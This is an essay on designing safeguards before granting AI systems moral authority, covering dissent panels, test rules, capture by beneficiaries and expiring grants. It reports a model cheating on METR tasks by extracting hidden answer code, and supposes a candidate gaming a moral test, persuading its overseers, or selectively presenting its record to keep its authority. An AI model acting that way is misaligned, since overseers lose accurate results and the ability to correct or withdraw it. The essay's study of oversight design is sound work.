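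A dissent panel should therefore compare the effects of the real counterargument and the empty message, and argue in both directions. If the argument about the brother's share changes four of the six models' answers and the empty message changes none, the models seem to be responding to reasons. If both messages change four, then agreement "after reflection" is very weak evidence about the quality of the reflection. A model whose answer no argument can change would also be a concern.

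### Appointed critics and real ones

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined experiments on devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against a proposal. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as finding that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth is more sceptical. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which groups of four discussed compensation for an injured person. Participants exchanged messages by computer, but the experimenters had written every message they received. In some groups, one supposed member argued for much higher compensation than the others wanted. Participants learned either that this was her real opinion or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, but her arguments were identical in both cases. Participants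 who faced the real dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Participants discussed a management problem with an advocate whose own view was unknown, opposed to the position she argued, or the same as it. None of the three improved participants' later solutions. A real dissenter with the same script led to more solutions and better ones. So even an advocate who was known to believe her case lost her effect because someone had asked her to argue it. Nemeth's explanation is that people don't seriously engage with someone who is playing a part because they can't change her mind.

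These results partly conflict with Schwenk's, but the studies measured different things. Nemeth and colleagues counted and graded ideas. Neither experiment tested whether a group reached the right decision, and there was no right amount of compensation. An exchange of scripted messages is also very different from an investigation that lasts months.

Sincerity matters more for a dissent panel's arguments than for its test results. If changing the narrator reverses five models' verdicts, the transcripts are evidence whatever the panel members think. But if the panel argues that the models' reasons are shallow, the people deciding whether to grant moral authority may dismiss the argument because the panel was appointed to object. It would be better to recruit people who already doubt the candidate, ask them to investigate rather than to object, and have each of them state which objections they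 believe. De Dreu and Weingart cite a finding that teams decide better when their members disagreed before the discussion, which is a reason to choose panel members by the views they had already put on record.

A critic may help even when mistaken. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, and that a single challenge frees other people to disagree. An evaluator's junior employee who privately doubts a candidate might be more willing to say so once the panel has argued against passing it.

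### The devil's advocate and the rise in canonisations

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began to have an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) gave this official, the Promotor of the Faith, a different job. The Promotor now chairs the meeting of theologians who assess the candidate, votes in it and writes its report. He also attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert without a vote. Nemeth writes that the Church eliminated the traditional position, but the office survived with these new duties.

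The number of saints then rose sharply. According to the Pew Research Center, John Paul II canonised 482 people, compared with about 300 in the previous 600 years. The Church may have approved more candidates because nobody was arguing against them, but the increase alone does not show this.

The evidence doesn't support such a simple conclusion, because several other things changed at the same time. McCleary and Barro (2022), in *Martyrs and Confessors*, study beatification, the stage before canonisation. Beatifications of non-martyrs rose from 0.7 a year before 1978 to 12 a year under John Paul II. McCleary and Barro point in particular to the Church's decisions to cut the waiting period before a case could begin from 50 years to five and to require one miracle at each stage instead of two. The reforms also let local bishops start cases and gather the evidence.

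John Paul II had his own reasons for naming more saints. McCleary and Barro think he was responding to competition from Pentecostal churches, and Barro and McCleary (2017) quote a scholar who says he liked to canonise people from outside Europe to show that holiness was possible anywhere. The beatification figures are grouped by pope, and he took office five years before the reform, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the new rules and how much from his preferences. The rate stayed high under his successors, at 12 a year under Benedict XVI and 10 under Francis, which suggests that his preferences weren't the only cause. But Benedict also inherited a backlog of cases. *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009* (Barro and McCleary, 2011) found that canonisations depend strongly on how many people are already beatified, so a surge in beatifications leads to a surge in canonisations. Group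 cases also distort the totals, since Francis's first canonisation included 813 martyrs.

The weaker devil's advocate may have contributed to the rise, but these figures don't show by how much. More saints doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. To show that the change did harm, someone would have to identify people who shouldn't have become saints and whom the old devil's advocate would have stopped. Similarly, if more models passed an agreement test after its dissent panel lost its powers, the extra passes might be mistakes, or the panel might have been blocking good models.

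The Church later heard from a sincere critic when it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her canonisation. It decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he improved the scrutiny of the evidence, though she offers no proof. John Paul II had waived three years of the waiting period in Mother Teresa's case. Under the 1983 rules, an invited critic had no vote and no way to slow the case.

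### Which powers should the panel have?

A dissent panel on an agreement test could have more power than Hitchens did.

| Power | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published minority report | Puts the objections in front of the public and the people who grant authority | They can ignore it |
| Forced delay | Gives the panel time to investigate and insiders time to come forward | A beneficiary can wait, and a good model stays unused |
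| Demand for a retest | Produces new evidence about a particular objection | May repeat the original mistake |
| Veto | Stops a bad candidate even if everyone else wants it to pass | Can block every pass |

Retesting the candidates a panel objects to often rejects nearly as many mediocre ones as a veto would, and far fewer good ones. Suppose 500 of the good candidates described earlier and 500 of the mediocre ones each take the 200-question test once. About 440 good candidates and 15 mediocre ones pass. Of those that passed, the panel objects to 80% of the mediocre candidates and, by mistake, 20% of the good ones.

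A panel with a veto stops 12 mediocre candidates and 88 good ones. If an objection instead only forces the candidate to pass again on 200 fresh questions, almost all of the 12 mediocre candidates are still stopped, but only about 11 of the 88 good ones are. The retest doesn't give a developer an extra chance to get lucky, because the candidate has to pass both times.

Retesting works in the example because the mediocre candidates passed by luck. A candidate that passed because it shares the reference models' mistakes would probably pass again. The panel therefore needs the right to decide what changes in the retest, such as which families the evaluator draws the reference models from or who narrates each case.

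Another risk of a general veto is that the panel could reject any candidate whose moral conclusions it disliked. That would give the panel itself a kind of moral authority, and every beneficiary and rival would try to get a friend appointed to it. The veto could instead cover only documented cheating, such as proof that the candidate learned from the reference models' answers, and lapse after six months unless a supervisory body confirmed it.

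The minority report is the weakest of the four powers, but it takes little effort and can be made harder to ignore. Under the 1983 rules, the cardinals and bishops receive the Promotor's written conclusions together with the theologians' votes. An agreement test could similarly require the evaluator to include the panel's report wherever it announces the score, and require the people granting authority to answer each objection in writing beforehand. A reasonable combination might be a report in every case, an automatic 90-day delay, up to two retests, and the narrow veto.

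### Who should sit on the panel?

Human sceptics are the obvious choice for the panel, because they can offer the sincere dissent that worked in Nemeth's experiments. But people who have built a career on doubting AI may find it hard to admit that a candidate is good, and they may all have similar doubts.

People who would lose by the handover have a stronger motive to look for faults. If the AI is going to decide how hospitals allocate treatment, the doctors and officials who currently make those decisions know which cases are difficult and which facts a short summary leaves out. They also want to keep their jobs, so others will discount their opinions, but this matters little when they produce a transcript that anyone can check. Patients should have seats on the panel too, since they would have to live with the AI's decisions.

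AI dissenters could do the repetitive work of checking answers. Trying six versions of 200 questions on six models produces 7,200 answers, far too many for a few people to examine closely. But an AI instructed to object is a devil's advocate. It can write a fluent objection to any answer, good or bad, so its objection is little evidence that the answer is wrong. It may also have learned from the same text as the models it criticises, and it may give way under pressure as easily as the models in the pressure study. Disagreement from a competent model is more informative if the model was neither instructed nor tuned to disagree.

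A mixed panel seems best, with people choosing the lines of attack and AI systems carrying them out. The rules for evaluators' pay mostly suit the panel too, including a flat fee from a pooled fund. Paying for each successful objection would reward the panel for reporting chance results. Members could serve a single fixed term, so nobody could offer them reappointment in return for a mild report.

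The appointments should also come before anyone knows which candidate the panel will examine. The 1983 rules let the cardinal who heads the department for saints' causes nominate a special Promotor for a particular case. An evaluator with the same power could choose a lenient critic for the candidate that most needed scrutiny.

The panel can't do much without access. It needs sealed copies of all six models to question after the scored run, along with the original transcripts, the lineage records and the register of earlier attempts. It should also be able to interview the developer's staff in private. Otherwise it would have to rely on published material, and a careful beneficiary will have left nothing useful there.

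### Rituals and persuasive candidates

Appointed dissent can become a ritual in which the panel objects, the officials thank it, and the candidate takes office with more credibility for having faced critics. Nemeth's first experiment suggests this could be worse than having no panel, because people who heard a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

One check on the panel is to publish how often its objections lead to a retest, a correction or a failure. If they lead to none over a long period, that could mean that the panel is useless or that all the candidates were good. To find out which, the supervisory body could test the panel with secretly distilled candidates, as it would test the evaluators. If the panel misses the copying, it needs better members or better access. If it reports the copying and the candidate passes anyway, the problem is with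 the people who read its reports.

The candidate might also convince the panel that it should pass. An AI capable enough for moral authority may argue better than anyone on the panel. Members who question it for months could change their minds, and they may not be able to tell whether they did so because it is right or because it is persuasive.

To check whether the candidate's persuasive skill is swaying members, the supervisory body could ask it to argue both sides. Half the members would hear its best case that it should pass, and the other half its best case that it should fail. If most members in each half end up agreeing with the case they heard, their agreement is better evidence of the candidate's skill than of its fitness. Some members could also avoid all contact with the candidate and read only plain summaries of its arguments written by someone else.

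Keeping members away from the candidate has a drawback, because an AI with better moral judgement than ours ought to be able to change our minds sometimes. If members who talked to it now support a pass and members who read the summaries don't, the panel should publish the argument that persuaded the first group and let outsiders try to answer it.

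## What stops the beneficiaries from changing or bypassing the rules?

A dissent panel with every power it needs could still lose those powers a month before an important candidate takes the test. The parties that gain from a pass include governments, which write laws, and large developers, which know how to lobby to change them. These parties can amend the rules, suspend them in an emergency, or let an AI take over decisions without calling it a handover.

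### One procedure for the 200-question test

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI to decide which patients receive scarce treatments. The table lists the safeguards in order. This procedure is only a sketch, because no government has adopted one like it.

| Step | Who acts | What they publish | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the rules | A rule-making body outside the ministry | Pass mark, marking rules, exclusions, test software and topics | Developers, by lobbying for easy topics |
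| Register the candidate | The developer hands over the model to an evaluator chosen by lot | Hash of the weights, lineage and earlier attempts | The developer, by renaming a failed model |
| Admit reference models | The evaluator draws families, then models, by lot | The result of the draw and the reason for each exclusion | A friend or rival of the developer, by offering a model tuned for the test |
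| Test | The evaluator runs the models, and a second evaluator marks the answers again | Hashes of the questions beforehand, questions and answers afterwards | Whoever supplies the computing, by restricting it |
| Hear dissent | The dissent panel | Its report, with every probe it tried | Future employers of its members |
| Decide | A separate granting body | A written answer to each objection | The ministry and the developer's investors, by pressing for a quick yes |
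| Set an expiry date | The granting body | The scope of the authority and the events that end it | The AI and its users, once they depend on it |

The rule-making body finishes before it knows which candidates will apply, which gives some protection against beneficiaries influencing the rules. Separate bodies write the rules, run the test and grant authority, so a beneficiary has to influence more than one of them. The granting body should be free to refuse a candidate that passed but not to approve one that failed, because that would let it treat the test as advice.

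### Rules left open can decide the result

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

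METR had its standard rule before the test, so nobody could choose the rule based on the result it gave. But METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust.

The choice among the same three rules could decide the result of a moral test. Suppose a candidate honestly matches the reference answers on 176 questions and gets ten more by reading a file the evaluator left accessible. If cheating counts as failure, the candidate scores 176 and fails. If those answers count as matches, it scores 186 and passes. If the evaluator drops the ten questions, the candidate scores 176 out of 190, or 92.6%, and passes. A model that cheats on a moral test presumably shouldn't receive moral authority whatever its score, but that has to be written into the rules before the run.

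The test software can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an AI must work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another. The first harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with it even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

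OpenAI had a stake in which harness people used. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that tests should use the settings of OpenAI's own products, which had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. About five weeks later, ARC Prize reported Astra's scores with both harnesses. ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things and that it will keep reporting both scores, clearly labelled.

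OpenAI's argument was reasonable, because a test that wipes a model's memory after each move is a poor guide to a product that keeps its memory. But the labels didn't stop people from mixing the two tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison people spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the minimal harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

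Reflection on a moral question also takes many steps, so the evaluator in an agreement test would face the same choice. If the software discards the candidate's reasoning after each objection, the candidate may answer the last objection without taking the first into account. The evaluator should test the AI with the software it will use in the hospital, and the grant of authority should cover only that combination of model and software.

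Small gaps in the rules can together make a candidate much more likely to pass, without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the rules leave four points open, such as how to mark ambiguous answers and when to drop a question, and settling each one in the 85% candidate's favour adds three matches to its score. If all four are settled that way, its expected score rises from 170 to 182 and its chance of passing from 3% to about 69%.

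The rules should also allow the evaluator to declare that a test produced no valid result, as METR in effect did. That outcome would grant no authority, and it would count as an attempt if the developer had caused it. If someone finds a mistake in the rules partway through a test, the evaluator could finish under the old rules, report how much the mistake mattered, and apply the correction to the next candidate.

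### How Anthropic changed its own commitment

Setting the rules in advance helps only if they stay fixed. Anthropic has rewritten a rule that restrained it, and the change is well documented. The rule was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy deals with safety rather than moral authority, but the developer of a moral AI would have similar reasons to change its own rules.

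Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

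Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

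Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company says it could have kept its commitment by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi argues that the new version of the policy basically gives up on hard commitments and relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. He could be right even if Anthropic's reasons were sincere. The company had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change openly. But anyone who had relied on the pledge found that it lasted only as long as Anthropic thought it made sense.

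Four more versions followed by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment in that case ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

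Some of the later changes made the policy stricter. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management, has had the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Others altered definitions. In July, for example, Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated AI research would not be crossed if AI tools sped up progress dramatically but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed.

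That definition also affects when Anthropic needs an outside review. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. The policy requires a review only when a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. There's no evidence that Anthropic changed how it measures research progress to affect when it needs a review, and the company says the threshold has proved difficult to define. But a beneficiary could weaken an agreement test in the same way, by leaving the pass mark at 180 and redefining an "attempt" or a "family" of models.

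Under the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no notice. It keeps a public log of changes, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of safety goals that Anthropic has completed or substantially modified. These records make changes easier to criticise but don't prevent them.

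Anthropic's safety policy still has some effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that the company activated part of the policy in November, ahead of its stock-market listing.

Anthropic says its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties judged every frontier developer's case for safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. An agreement test that a developer writes for itself relies entirely on the developer's willingness.

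### When the safeguards fail together

The calculation for reference models that copy from one source also applies to safeguards. Suppose each of the five safeguards has a 20% chance of missing a bad candidate. If they fail independently, all five miss it about once in 3,000 times. If there is also a 5% chance that one beneficiary has disabled all of them, all five miss it about once in 20 times.

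The same few companies could supply the reference models, fund the evaluators, provide the computing, and later hire people from the evaluators and the dissent panel. The rules might allow each of these links on its own. The rule-making body should therefore keep one public record of every company's links to the procedure and limit how many links each company can have. For example, a company that supplies a reference model might not be allowed to supply computing for the same test.

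A government can own the test and also gain from a pass. The health ministry would save money and gain political cover if the AI took over. If the ministry also appoints the rule-makers and pays the evaluator, their independence from developers doesn't help much. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international AI project as one protection against power grabs, and an international test would similarly reduce any one government's influence. But governments that all wanted to hand over unpopular decisions could still agree on an easy test.

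Rivalry between countries could lead governments to waive the rules in an emergency. A minister might say that a hostile country's AI is already directing its economy and that there is no time for secret questions and a 90-day delay. The minister's argument resembles Anthropic's about careful developers falling behind, and in some emergencies it might be right. A complete ban on waivers would probably collapse in the first serious crisis, so it seems better to limit them in advance. A waiver might let a candidate AI make decisions in one field for 30 days, and it might take effect only after two separate bodies had signed it and it had been published. The government could renew it only if the candidate had started the test, and people would still make any irreversible decisions.

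An AI can also gain authority gradually, without anyone deciding to grant it. Suppose doctors review 1,000 of the AI's recommendations a year. In the first year they overturn 80, and three years later they overturn four. The doctors still sign every decision, so the ministry can say no handover has taken place and no test is needed.

Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handoff to involve some discrete decisions, because AIs would eventually need control over the legal system. That may be true of the last step, but by then AIs could already be making most of the decisions in hospitals, banks and ministries, and it would be very hard to act on a failing test result.

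The rules should therefore require a test when human approval becomes a formality. Doctors may rarely overturn the AI's recommendations simply because its advice is good, so the hospital could check by adding 20 deliberately bad recommendations to the year's cases, with someone ready to stop any that the doctors approve. If the doctors reject 18, they are still making the decisions. If they reject three, the AI already has moral authority in practice, and the hospital should either put it through the test or reduce its role.

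### Conflicts between the safeguards

If the questions stay secret until after the test, the public has to trust someone in the meantime. Under Anthropic's rules for its risk reports, the company has to disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason. When there is an external review, a reviewer who has seen the fuller text says publicly whether the redactions are reasonable. The evaluator of an agreement test could adapt this approach by listing everything it is withholding, giving a release date for each item, and having an outsider check the list.

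Close access can reduce an evaluator's freedom. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In an agreement test, the evaluator's access should come from the law, because a developer that grants access by contract can ask for control over publication in return.

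More varied reference models make the test harder to pass. Suppose the hard questions have right answers, and every model, including the candidate, independently finds the right answer 60% of the time. With 150 easy questions and 50 hard ones, the candidate matches the panel on about 177 questions on average and passes about 22% of the time. If a shared source makes the candidate match the panel on 90% of the hard questions, it passes almost every time.

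With 200 hard questions and independent reference models, a candidate that was always right would match the panel's majority only about 137 times, because the majority would be wrong on the other 63. After a few such failures, developers would probably call the diversity rule unrealistic and ask for a more uniform panel. It would be better to set a pass mark that suits a varied panel before anyone sees a candidate. If the reference models rarely agree, the evaluator should report that there is no convergence to test against.

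### Who may amend the rules, and when

If only a separate body could amend the rules, a developer or ministry could not change them alone. Courts, universities, patients' groups and opposition parties could each appoint some of its members for a single term. Beneficiaries would then lobby that body, and whoever appointed a majority of its members would control the test.

Delaying amendments helps even if the body that makes them isn't neutral. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in Congress's pay can't take effect until after the next House election, so members who vote for a rise can't be sure of receiving it. If amendments to the test applied only to candidates registered at least a year after they were adopted, a developer couldn't use an amendment to rescue a model that was about to fail.

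However, a year is a long time in AI. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A one-year delay would have kept all of them from taking effect before 2027, including the one that gave the trust more power over external reviews.

Changes that tighten the rules could take effect sooner than changes that loosen them, but someone has to classify each change, and a single update can contain both kinds. Anthropic's July update required the company to disclose redactions, but it also reduced the group guaranteed a fully unredacted risk report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. The amending body should vote on such changes separately and delay any whose effect is unclear. A rival might also seek a sudden tightening to block a particular candidate, so neither kind of change should apply to a candidate that has already registered.

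### Authority that expires

Limits on the grant of moral authority protect people if the other safeguards fail. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The grant could likewise end on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer changed the model, someone proved that the questions had leaked, or the AI began to decide kinds of cases that the test didn't cover.

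Bentham's Bulldog also wants people to be able to reverse an early handoff through a legal process, which he compares to a constitutional convention. But a legal process is not enough if nobody can still do the work. Doctors who haven't allocated treatments for five years may have lost the skill. The hospital could leave a random tenth of cases to them, which would keep them in practice and provide decisions to compare with the AI's.

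Expiry would sometimes disqualify good AIs. The good candidate described earlier passes 88% of the time at a mark of 180, so it has a 53% chance of passing five yearly renewals in a row. Allowing one retest after each failed renewal would raise that to about 93%. A mediocre candidate that got through by luck would have about a 6% chance of passing its first renewal.

An AI that already has authority may be able to influence whether that authority is renewed, for example by presenting its record selectively. People who depend on the AI will also want it to stay. The authority should therefore expire unless the body that granted it renews it, and that body should base its decision on records the AI doesn't control.

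Of the three remedies, expiry looks the most useful, because it limits the harm even when a beneficiary has gained control of the amending body or waited out a delay. It still needs the other two, because without them a beneficiary could abolish the expiry date.

### The cost of refusing a good AI

All these protections make it more likely that a good AI will receive authority late or never. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this could be very harmful. Past societies committed serious moral errors, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. He doubts that AI advisers would be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike, such as advice to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. He compares giving humans a veto over a wiser AI to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

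He also argues that the risk of an irreversible handoff doesn't make human control the safe default. People have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods too. If digital minds eventually outnumber humans, neglecting their interests could harm far more beings than a handoff would disenfranchise.

The chess comparison holds only if the AI has better judgement, which the test is supposed to help establish. Bentham's Bulldog also wants strong evidence of alignment before a handoff, so his argument doesn't support skipping the test. But it does mean the granting body should count the harm from delay as well as the harm from a mistaken pass.

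In the earlier example, the odds were about 29 to 1 that a candidate that passed on its first attempt was good rather than mediocre. If a high match rate reflects good moral judgement, granting authority is worthwhile when the harm from a mediocre AI would be less than 29 times the benefit from a good one. A one-year grant over some hospital treatments might meet that condition where a permanent grant over an entire legal system might not, so narrow and temporary grants could let good AIs start sooner.

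The ministry could also try to measure how much harm a rejection does. A rejected candidate could make recommendations on real cases for a year without the doctors seeing them. A mixed panel could then compare those recommendations with the doctors' decisions without knowing which were which. If the panel usually preferred the AI's recommendations, that would be some evidence that the rejection had harmed patients and that the rules were too strict.
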